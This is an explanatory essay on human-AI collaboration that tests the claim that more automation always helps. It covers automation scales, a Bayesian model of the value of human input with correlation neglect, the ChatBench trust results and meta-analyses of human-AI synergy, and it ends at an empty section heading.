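# Does More Automation Always Improve Human-AI Performance? What Is Lost When People Are Left Out

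## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Automation means having a machine carry out a task, or part of one, that a person did or could do. Autonomy is how far an AI system decides and acts without asking a person or waiting for one. Engineers have argued over how much of each to build into machines since at least the 1970s, when the debate was about undersea robots. Today it is mostly about AI agents, programs that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps.

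People often assume that more automation is better. Stated strictly, the claim is that whenever people and an AI system share a task, giving the system more autonomy makes the joint result better, or at least no worse. Few people would defend the claim in those words, but it is easy to believe. In *Automation*, an overview of the field, the engineer Thomas Sheridan defines automation broadly as whatever computers and machines do for people faster, more accurately and more efficiently than people would do it themselves. This definition covers only work that machines do better than people, so adding automation looks like an improvement.

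There are better reasons too. A person who does not have to approve every step can do something else. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers about their own tasks. Where workers were at least moderately keen on automation, 69% of responses gave freeing up time for high-value work as a reason. Work also goes faster when the agent does not have to wait for answers. People also make mistakes, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, point out that when the material is too complex for users to follow, their intervention may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone.

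Some field data also fit the claim. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on how the company's own staff used Claude Code, its programming agent. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Autonomy and success rose together, but the models and the product were also improving, and a better agent needs less intervention. The figures therefore don't show whether the added autonomy caused the success.

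### Capability and autonomy

Solving that problem requires separating what a system can do from what people let it do without them. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. They imagine giving one agent, with a fixed model and set of tools, a single request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent's capability stays the same, and only the user's role changes, from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch the logs or press an emergency off-switch.

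Capability and autonomy can each increase without the other. If a firm switches to a stronger model but still requires approval for every step, the system becomes more capable but no more autonomous. Turning off the approval prompts gives the same model more autonomy. Claude Code requires approval for each action by default, and Anthropic found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Even a very limited program can be highly autonomous. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision.

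Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, trace some of the confusion to the word "autonomy", which has two everyday senses. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does in a single room. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, which the Mars rover largely lacked because NASA engineers controlled it tightly. Here, "autonomy" means self-directedness.

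The distinction between an agent's capability and its autonomy is now fairly standard in theory. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance framework from 2026, an assessment of an agent's capability can inform how much autonomy an organisation allows it, but does not determine it. However, most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A fair test of the claim would keep the AI fixed and vary only how much it does without asking.

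### Scales of automation

That requires a way to measure how much automation there is. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. They did not think anyone could yet build a fully autonomous robot for such work, and they offered levels of automation as a way to get some of the benefits without one. The original table ran to three pages. The table below paraphrases the better-known condensed version, which Johnson and colleagues reprint, using booking a flight as the task.

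| Level | What the computer does | Booking a flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | The traveller phones the airline |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A search page lists every flight that day |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Three flights appear |
| 4 | Suggests one | One flight appears, and the traveller books it |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The purchase waits for a "yes" |
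| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The purchase goes through in ten minutes unless the traveller stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The ticket arrives by email |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The traveller has to ask what the computer bought |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | The traveller may or may not hear about it |
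| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing the traveller does affects the booking |

Level 5 is a familiar arrangement. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for customer-service agents, requires the agent to list the details of a booking and get an explicit "yes" before it changes the database. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the case for such middle levels is that an operator who stays involved keeps a better grasp of the situation.

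A real agent rarely operates at one level, though. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, includes autonomy as a setting the user can change. Under "Self-directed", the agent gathers information and prepares drafts freely but stops before a key step, one that is irreversible, affects another person or spends money. It would search for flights unprompted, then wait before paying. Under "Autonomous", it doesn't stop before key steps, so it would also buy the ticket.

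So an agent may have no single level. Sheridan and Verplank limited their table to "a single elemental decisive step", as Johnson and colleagues note, but later researchers applied it to whole jobs. The order of the levels is not entirely reliable either. At level 3 the computer appears to have little power, but if the traveller has no other way to see the flights it left out, it has already made much of the decision.

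Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with part of this by dividing a task into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree:

- acquiring information (collecting fares and timetables)
- analysing it (ranking the flights, estimating whether a connection is too tight)
- deciding (picking the 9:40)
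- acting (paying and issuing the ticket).

The "Self-directed" assistant is highly automated in the early stages and much less so in the last. Two agents with the same average level of automation could divide the work in opposite ways, so there is no reason to expect the same results from them. The four stages still leave out how the person's and the machine's actions depend on each other, which is Johnson and colleagues' main complaint about level scales.

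Shao and colleagues come at the matter from the person's side. Their Human Agency Scale grades tasks by how much human involvement they need, so its numbers run the opposite way to Sheridan and Verplank's. At H1 the AI handles the task entirely on its own. At H2 it needs minimal human input for the best performance. H3 is an equal partnership that outperforms either party alone. At H4 the AI needs human input to complete the task, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. They stress that a higher level is not inherently better. (*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) uses the same five levels under the labels A1 to A5.)

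They then had workers and 52 AI experts rate 844 tasks from 104 occupations. The experts put travel agents mostly at H1, which would leave a task like booking a flight to AI. Workers generally wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary, and H3 was the level they most often wanted in 47 of the 104 occupations. The definition of H3 includes "outperforming either alone", but the survey asked only how much collaboration a task would need. It didn't measure performance, so the result doesn't show that partnership works best in those 47 occupations. The experts also agreed with one another only moderately (0.51 on an index where 1 is perfect), and they were judging the systems of early 2025.

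### Three scores

Measuring performance requires three scores for the same task: human-only (H), AI-only (A) and combined (C). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines two outcomes from them. Augmentation means the combined score beats the human-only score (C > H). Synergy means it beats both the human-only and the AI-only score (C > max(H, A)).

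With some invented scores out of 100:

| Task | Human-only | AI-only | Combined | Augmentation? | Synergy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting insurance claims | 60 | 80 | 72 | Yes | No |
| Planning a conference | 60 | 50 | 72 | Yes | Yes |

In both rows the person scores 60 alone and 72 with the AI. A study that compared only "person" with "person plus AI" would report the same 12-point gain twice, and a manager might reasonably conclude that the partnership works in both places. Yet taking the person out would raise the score on the claims by 8 points and cut the score on the conference by 22. The number that separates the two cases is the one such a study never collects. What it can show is whether the person should have the AI. Whether the AI should have the person is a different question. (Leaving out the human-only score causes the mirror-image trouble: a person may improve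 on the AI and still do better without it.)

People working with an AI sometimes outperform both people alone and the AI alone, and sometimes they don't. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design on several tasks, each with an AI that was 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, a large improvement but still worse than the AI alone. In classifying images of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. The average result across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled was augmentation without synergy, as in the hotel task.

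Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is still a useful measure where full automation is ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons. If a person has to sign the form anyway, using the AI alone is not an option, and the sensible question is whether the AI helps that person. Even then, the scores cover only what the researchers chose to measure. A combination that ties on accuracy may take much longer.

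The human-only and AI-only scores correspond roughly to levels 1 and 10, the ends of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The levels in between combine the two in different ways, so a task has many possible combined scores, and a low one may reflect a poor division of work rather than a person who adds nothing. Feng and colleagues propose a test that moves along the scale. The agent first runs with no user, and each later round adds a little more user involvement until the agent passes a set threshold. This finds the least involvement needed to pass, but because the test stops there, it would miss any further improvement that a more involved user might bring.

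If more autonomy always helped, the score would never fall as autonomy rose from level 1 to level 10, and no combination of person and AI could beat the AI alone. The bird image results refute that claim, using a simple design and an ordinary task. They are very little evidence against the weaker claim that more autonomy usually helps, or helps once the AI is good enough. The useful question is therefore when more autonomy helps, and the answer depends a good deal on what the person can contribute.

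### What a person may supply

Anthropic has some evidence on this from a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code and 500,000 human interruptions, grouped by why the agent stopped or why the person cut in. Claude did the grouping and the work was overwhelmingly programming, so the percentages are a rough guide. They match a list that one could also draw up for the flight:

- Facts the AI lacks. The traveller had a knee operation last month and needs an aisle seat. Missing technical context or corrections was the most common reason for people to interrupt, at 32%.
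- The goal itself. Only the traveller can say whether a cheap fare matters more than arriving rested. Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and another 13% of its stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests.
- Judgement of quality. An itinerary can meet every stated requirement and still be one that the traveller would never accept. Workers in Shao and colleagues' survey could pick the need for validation or oversight as a reason for staying involved.
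- Correction of errors. The agent has chosen Portland, Maine, and the meeting is in Oregon.
- Authorisation. Somebody has to release the money. Requests for missing credentials or access made up 12% of the agent's stops, and requests for approval or confirmation 11%.

Unlike the rest, authorisation need not improve the result. The traveller's "yes" may leave the booking unchanged and still settle who is responsible for it.

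The timing of the traveller's input also matters. A traveller who writes "aisle seat, home by six on Friday" in the request gives the agent a fact and part of the goal before it starts, so it can work at level 7 without losing either. An objection that the traveller will think of only on seeing the itinerary is harder to provide in advance.

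## A model of when human input improves the result

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model based on how much one party's information adds to the other's and how much people lose by combining the two badly. Much the same considerations apply when a traveller tells a booking agent that they want an aisle seat. This helps only if the agent doesn't already know and the traveller can pass it on without making the rest of the booking worse. A traveller who takes over the whole booking to secure the seat may end up on a worse flight.

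### What information is worth

The model covers a single decision whose outcome depends on something unknown, Y, such as whether a patient has a disease. The person has some information about Y, called H, and the AI has some, called A. In the previous section, H and A stood for scores. A loss function measures how bad each possible decision would be for each possible value of Y.

The value of some information S is the largest reduction in expected loss that it could bring:

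v(S) = (lowest expected loss with no information) − (lowest expected loss with S)

The value of information S can't be negative, since anyone can ignore it. The joint value, v(A,H), is the value of having both parties' information and using it perfectly. Perfect use means following Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. This is hard because it requires knowing how reliable each source is and how much their information overlaps.

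Amin and colleagues mostly work with v(A,H) − v(H), the value that the AI adds for someone who already has H, because their main interest is in when an AI should assist a person. Deciding whether to keep the person calls for the reverse, the marginal value of human input:

v(H|A) = v(A,H) − v(A)

How well a person does alone is a poor guide to this number. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above, say, 50%, neither would ever lead to treatment alone, so each has a value of zero by itself. Together they have considerable value, because two flags would justify treatment. But if the doctor and the AI read the same X-ray in the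 same way, adding one to the other achieves almost nothing, even if both are excellent.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the marginal value of human input from past cases, using only the AI's predictions, the human decisions and the true outcomes. One statistical model predicts the outcome from the AI's predictions alone, and a second also uses the human decisions. The estimate is the difference in payoff between the best decisions under each model. It leaves out anything people knew that didn't affect their decisions. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, people's decisions improved more when the AI had more of the information they lacked, as the theory predicts.

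### When to keep the person

The behavioural penalty is the performance lost because people combine their own information with the AI's imperfectly. If L₀ is the lowest expected loss with no information, then:

- AI-only loss = L₀ − v(A)
- combined loss = L₀ − v(A,H) + behavioural penalty

So the combination beats the AI alone when

v(A,H) − v(A) > behavioural penalty.

In words, keep the person if what they know and the AI doesn't is worth more than what they lose in combining the two. This is a rearrangement of a theorem that Amin and colleagues prove about the other comparison: the AI helps the person when v(A,H) − v(H) exceeds the same penalty. Synergy requires both. (The theorem holds for a family of loss functions that includes squared error. For these, the penalty equals the average loss from making the actual decision instead of the ideal one.)

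This invented example, which is simpler than anything in the paper, shows how the condition can reverse. A builder and an AI are estimating how far a job will run over budget. The overrun is X1 + X2 + X3, where X1 is the effect of material prices, X2 of the weather and X3 of the state of the walls. The three are independent, and each has a mean of zero. X1 and X3 each have a variance of 1, and X2 has a variance of 0.25. The AI sees X1 and X2, the builder sees X2 and X3, and the loss is the squared error.

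The AI reports X1 + X2 and misses X3, so its expected loss is 1. The builder alone misses X1 and also has an expected loss of 1. A builder who realised that the AI's figure already included the weather (X2) would add only X3 to it, and the expected loss would be zero. If the builder instead adds the two reports together, the total counts X2 twice and is wrong by X2. The expected loss is then 0.25, which is still lower than the AI's alone.

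Now the AI gets photographs of the walls and learns half the variance of X3.

| Expected loss or value | Before the photographs | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 1 | 0.5 |
| Builder alone | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect combination | 0 | 0 |
| Builder who adds the reports | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Marginal value of human input | 1 | 0.5 |
| Behavioural penalty | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The builder still knows things about the walls that the AI doesn't, and that knowledge improves the result by 0.5. But adding the reports now counts the weather and half the walls twice, which worsens the result by 0.75, so full automation does better.

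The AI improved, but the combination got worse. The builder still loses less with the AI (0.75) than without it (1), but more than the AI alone (0.5), so this is now augmentation without synergy. If the builder stopped double-counting the weather but not the walls, the loss would fall to 0.5, which only matches the AI alone. Each time the AI learns something the builder knows, the builder has to find out and adjust.

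### How overlap changes the order

Adding up reports in this way is correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues base their main results on it. In their model, the evidence is a large number of small cues, each a noisy measurement of the same truth. The person and the AI each see some of the cues. Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person also sees.

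Let h be the precision of the person's information (one divided by the variance of its error), a the precision of the AI's, and p the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. With squared error, the three losses are:

- human-only: 1/(p + h)
- AI-only: 1/(p + a)
- combined, with correlation neglect: 1/(p + h + a) + 2λa/(p + h + a)²

The first term of the combined loss is the loss the person would have if the two sources really were independent. The second is the extra loss from their overlap, partly because the AI adds less new information and partly because the person counts the shared cues twice.

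Comparing the three losses gives the paper's regimes. Augmentation, as before, means that the AI makes the person better, and impairment means that it makes the person worse. Complementarity is the paper's word for synergy. In the automation regime, the AI alone does best. Which regimes occur, and their order as the AI improves, depend on the overlap.

The AI helps the person when a > (p + h)(2λ − 1). If λ is below one half, the right-hand side is negative and even a very weak AI helps, since it brings more new evidence than old. Above one half, the AI has to reach that threshold first. The AI alone beats the combination when 2λa(p + a) > h(p + h + a), a threshold that falls as overlap rises. The two thresholds meet when λ = ½ + h/(2(p + h)), and beyond that point synergy is impossible. Setting p and h to 1, as Amin and colleagues do in their charts, gives these ranges for the AI's precision:

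| Overlap | Person alone is best | Combination is best | AI alone is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (λ = 0.45) | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Middling (λ = 0.67) | Up to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (λ = 0.85) | Up to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

The row for middling overlap is the least intuitive. A weak AI mostly repeats what the person already knew, and the person mistakes the repetition for confirmation. It is then better to withhold the AI's advice until the AI improves. Amin and colleagues cite an experiment with radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues as a case where AI predictions made some diagnoses worse. At high overlap, there is no period when working together helps, and the AI should replace the person as soon as it performs better.

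In these results, overlap is a fixed feature of the task. Amin and colleagues justify this by supposing that a better AI draws more cues at random from the same pool, so it picks up new and redundant ones in constant proportion. But the builder's AI could improve only by learning what the builder knew, and the shared part of its information rose from 20% to 43% of the variance. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of data, such as photographs, can change the overlap.

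### Does full automation eventually win?

In every row of the table, the AI alone ends up performing best, and Amin and colleagues conclude that "automation is inevitable" as AI improves, provided that people's use of AI stays as it is. The conclusion also depends on other conditions in the mathematics.

Whether the AI does better alone than combined with a person depends partly on what information is available to it. If its information doesn't overlap with the person's, correlation neglect does no harm because the two sources are independent, and in this model the AI alone never outperforms the combination. With an overlap of 0.2 and the same settings as in the table, the AI has to be about 3.1 times as precise as the person to do better alone. It may never reach that threshold, because its precision can't exceed that of all the information it can access. If that information contains only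 three times as much evidence as the person has, a better model won't make the AI precise enough. A surgeon's sense of how tissue feels, for example, might be unavailable to the AI until someone builds a sensor for it.

The other condition is how well the person combines their own information with the AI's. If they do it perfectly, the penalty is zero, and the AI alone can at best match the two together. It matches them if it eventually learns everything the person knows, and then any time or money spent on involving the person makes full automation the better choice. Otherwise, the only reason for full automation in this model is human error in using the AI, so it matters whether people can improve.

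In an experiment reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid people to estimate a number from computer-generated signals. In one task, the four signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw these signals. Another group saw 12, then 10.5, 11 and 6, which are the averages of 12 with each of the other signals. The second group had the same information and could have worked back to 7.75, but averaging the numbers at face value gives 9.88, because the 12 is included in all of them. Across the ten tasks, many people did roughly that, while others fully corrected for the repetition. The bias almost disappeared when Enke and Zimmermann reduced the problem to two pieces of information. It also largely disappeared when the same people saw both versions of the problem, which drew their attention to the repetition.

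That is encouraging, since a person with one AI adviser also has only two opinions to combine. However, the participants knew how the messages were constructed. Users of an AI system rarely know what its answer is based on, and presenting the answer better may not help them find out. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays of the AI's advice led people to agree with it more often but didn't make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Practice alone may not be enough either. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports no overall learning in an experiment without feedback. But in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people did learn which assistants to rely on when they were told the right answers.

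"Inevitable" is therefore too strong. In the model, full automation tends to win when the AI can access most of what people know and people don't learn to adjust for this. Both conditions seem common, and AI is improving faster than most people change their habits.

### A test on ChatBench

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same six researchers, adapts the model to right-or-wrong answers and adds a second way for people to go wrong, through how much they trust the AI. Trust is the weight a person gives the AI's evidence, as a fraction of the weight Bayes' rule would give it. At 1, the person gives the AI's evidence its full weight, and below 1, the person discounts it.

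The data come from ChatBench, an existing study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first answered alone and said how confident they were, then saw a response from one of two AI models and gave a final answer. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 such pairs of answers, keeping only those where the AI gave a definite answer.

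Workers were 61.2% accurate alone and 82.4% accurate with the AI. Yet their estimated trust was only 0.285, so they gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the ideal weight. For most answers, the AI had been either always right or always wrong in repeated trials, which would imply infinite confidence, so Kong and colleagues capped it. Depending on the cap, the trust estimate ranges from 0.22 to 0.37, still far below the ideal of 1.

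| AI model | Workers with the AI | AI alone | Regime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% | Automation |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% | Boundary between complementarity and automation |

With GPT-4o, workers were right on 51 questions that the model had got wrong, and wrong on 89 that it had got right. They contributed something, but they lost more by not taking good advice. With Llama, a much smaller model, the two kinds of case were nearly equal in number, and the difference in the table could easily be due to chance.

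Kong and colleagues then simulated a better-calibrated worker, who picked whichever answer was more likely to be right given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. When the worker and GPT-4o disagreed, this rule chose the AI's answer 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the real workers. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the real workers. The real workers could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule ignored, and apparently they could often tell when it was bad.

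These results give the original model mixed support. They show a behavioural penalty, which with GPT-4o was larger than the marginal value of human input. But the regimes in the table come from comparing accuracies directly, so they would hold even if the theory were wrong. The data also reject strict correlation neglect, the assumption behind the original thresholds; the main problem among these workers was too little trust.

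There is also no dependable way yet to measure overlap. Kong and colleagues' preferred method estimates it at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, with plausible differences between subjects, from about 0.20 in mathematics to roughly zero in moral reasoning. Their other method gives much higher estimates, 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, and reverses the order of the two models.

Low trust somewhat strengthens the case for eventual automation. In the follow-up model, a person with a trust of 0.285 does worse than the AI alone once the AI is about 2.3 times as capable, even if the two share no evidence. Both AI models in the study date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. But raising trust doesn't always help. When the AI is weak and mostly repeats what the person knows, discounting its advice limits the damage from double-counting.

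### What the model leaves out

In both papers, the AI gives advice and the person makes the final decision. The penalty depends on how people combine the two judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a method that spares people from judging the AI's advice. A person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie.

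Berger and colleagues simulated this on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, in areas such as skin cancer and fake videos. The method beat the usual arrangement in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People who disagreed with a correct AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while the independent tie-breaker chose that answer 71% of the time. The method did worse when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right in 77% of cases. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the model assigns no cost to people's time.

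Delay and effort are simple enough to add. If involving the person costs c, in the same units as the loss, the condition becomes

v(A,H) − v(A) > behavioural penalty + c.

Before the photographs, the builder's net contribution was 0.75. If the delay from waiting for the builder's estimate would outweigh that contribution, the AI should go ahead without it.

Unclear goals are harder to fit into the model. It takes the loss function as known, but in the flight example only the traveller can supply it. One could treat the traveller's preferences as part of the unknown Y, so that they count as information the AI lacks. This works if the traveller knows what they want and can say so. It doesn't work well for someone who finds out what they want by looking at the options, because the model has no second round.

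The model leaves out loss of skill because it treats the person's knowledge, H, as the same whichever arrangement performs better. A builder who stops making estimates will probably get worse at them, so the marginal value of the builder's input on the next job depends partly on who did the estimate for this one.

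## What pooled experiments on human-AI combinations found

Few experiments directly measure the marginal value of human input or the behavioural penalty, but many report the three scores. Vaccaro and colleagues statistically combined the results of such experiments in a meta-analysis. They searched for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that gave all three scores in enough detail. These papers contain 106 experiments, many of which tested several versions of a task or an AI, so there are 370 comparisons.

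### Putting the results on one scale

Predicting house prices and classifying images don't share a unit. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = correction × (average combined score − average baseline score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants, and the correction factor, slightly below 1, removes a bias in small samples. The baseline for synergy is the person or the AI alone, whichever performs better, and the baseline for augmentation is the person alone. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

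Suppose a human-AI combination scores 4 points below the AI alone. If the standard deviation is 8 points, g is about −0.5, and if it is 20 points, g is about −0.2. The same loss gives a larger effect size when participants' scores vary less, so g can't be read as a number of points.

Average synergy was −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the typical combination did slightly worse than the better of the human or AI alone. Average augmentation was 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), so the AI usually helped the person. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high because studies where AI helped people appeared more likely to be published. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this bias for synergy.

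Finding out what would happen without the person requires comparing the combination with the AI alone, which neither average does. In that comparison, the average was 0.30 in the combination's favour, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), reported that human-AI teams didn't surpass AI systems working on their own, which is true only in the sense that the teams' advantage falls just short of statistical significance. The pooled data don't show that dropping the person would have helped on average.

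| Comparisons | Number | Combined vs better of the two | Combined vs person alone | Combined vs AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |

(Some figures that ought to match, such as −0.54 and −0.53, differ slightly because they come from separately fitted models.)

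The true effects on synergy also vary widely, with an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1, several times the size of the average. Among 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the combination beat both the person and the AI in 140, and beat the AI working alone in 165, or about half. Without more information about the specific task, these pooled results give little basis for choosing between a combination and full automation on tasks like these.

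### Who is better alone

Whether combining a person with an AI helped depended on which did better alone. When the AI was better alone, adding the person lowered the result by 0.54 (interval −0.71 to −0.37). When the person was better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

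Their main illustration is an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong with fake hotel reviews and bird images, in which the AI was 73% accurate at both tasks. A rough calculation shows how differently people used equally accurate advice. It assumes that the person's errors and the AI's were independent, and that the combination was right whenever both would have been right alone and wrong whenever both would have been wrong. On the hotel reviews, where people alone were 55% accurate, only one of the two would then be right in about 48% of cases. To reach 69% overall, people must have chosen the correct answer in about 60% of those cases. They would have done better by always following the AI, which would have been correct in 69% of them.

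In the bird task, people alone were 81% accurate, and only one of the two, the person or the AI, would be right in about 36% of cases. A combined score of 90% means that people picked the correct answer in 86% of those cases, while always trusting themselves would have been correct in only 61%. They could apparently tell when the AI was wrong about a bird and when it was right about something they had missed.

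People and AI can outperform either one alone even when the AI is the stronger of the two. In a study by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave the AI feedback on particular features, and the AI then produced the assessment. The therapists alone were 75% accurate, the AI alone 87% and the combination 93%. Hemmer and colleagues trained an AI to classify images and to estimate how well a person would do on each one. The AI classified the images on which its own estimated accuracy was higher and passed the rest to the person, an arrangement called deferral. The combination was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

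In both cases, the AI alone did better than the person alone, but the person still improved the result without having to judge every AI answer. Only three of the 106 experiments fixed a division of labour like this in advance. In the third, an AI drafted summaries of posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than those people wrote from scratch (5.8). The average synergy for the three experiments was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell whether dividing the work generally helps.

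### Feedback and explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference to synergy, although explanations should help if the problem is that people can't tell when to trust the AI. Showing how confident the AI was made no significant difference either.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason: most participants never learned whether the AI had been right. (This paper is separate from the tie-breaking study in the previous section.) They reviewed all 74 studies and recorded what chances to learn each one gave. The typical study had a single session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 studies gave such feedback, and they made up 98 of the 370 comparisons.

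| Studies | Comparisons | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Among studies with explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher in those that also gave feedback (interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The firmest result in the table is that people who got explanations but never learned the right answers did worse with the AI than the better of the human or the AI did alone. The estimate for explanations with feedback is positive, but it rests on 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero.

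The pattern makes sense. Suppose an AI's explanation for flagging a hotel review as fake is that the reviewer kept mentioning a husband. A participant who is told after each review whether it was fake can learn whether that kind of reason is usually a good one. Without feedback, the explanation may sound equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong, and the participant has no way to learn the difference.

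But these are comparisons between studies. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of whatever else distinguished those ten studies. For instance, researchers may be more likely to give feedback on tasks where an AI's mistakes are easy to spot, and synergy would then be higher on those tasks even without feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues added the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded to the analysis one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same in all 12 models. This makes those characteristics a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

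The benefit of feedback could also be larger than estimated, because most studies reported only average performance over all trials, including early ones before participants had learned anything. In three datasets with results for each trial, people came to follow a better-performing AI over time, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

The implications for chatbots, which can explain themselves at any length, are less clear. Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, told Max Planck Neuroscience, in *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), that conversation might make personalised feedback easier to provide. He added that a chatbot's own answers can be wrong and so don't count as independent feedback. A user who asks the chatbot whether it was right is therefore in the same position as the participants who received explanations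 but no feedback.

### Advice from older systems

In almost all of these experiments, an AI advised a person, who then made the decision. Berger, Burton and colleagues recorded the level of automation and found that the AI offered one solution in 283 comparisons and several in 85. Only 2 comparisons had an AI that acted unless the person vetoed it. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, nearly all the combinations therefore fall between levels 2 and 4, while the AI-only scores are at level 10. The data can show whether advice beats full automation, but they provide almost no evidence about the levels in between, where most questions about AI agents arise. An average of −0.23 does not rule out an intermediate arrangement that beats both.

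Every comparison also came from a laboratory or online setting in which participants had only one task, so the scores leave out any benefit from freeing people for other work. Most experiments measured only one aspect of performance, usually accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few very serious errors may be worth keeping even if average accuracy falls. Because every study had to report all three scores, the collection leaves out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone.

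The AI systems are old, too. The search for studies ended about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and in 65 comparisons the AI was a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which researchers simulate the system. Average synergy rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023, though the 2023 estimate has an interval from −0.21 to 0.44. The rise may mean that better AI makes a better partner. But better AI also outperforms people working alone on more tasks, and adding a person to the AI made results worse on tasks of that kind. The pooled data can't show which effect would be larger with current systems.

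### Creative work

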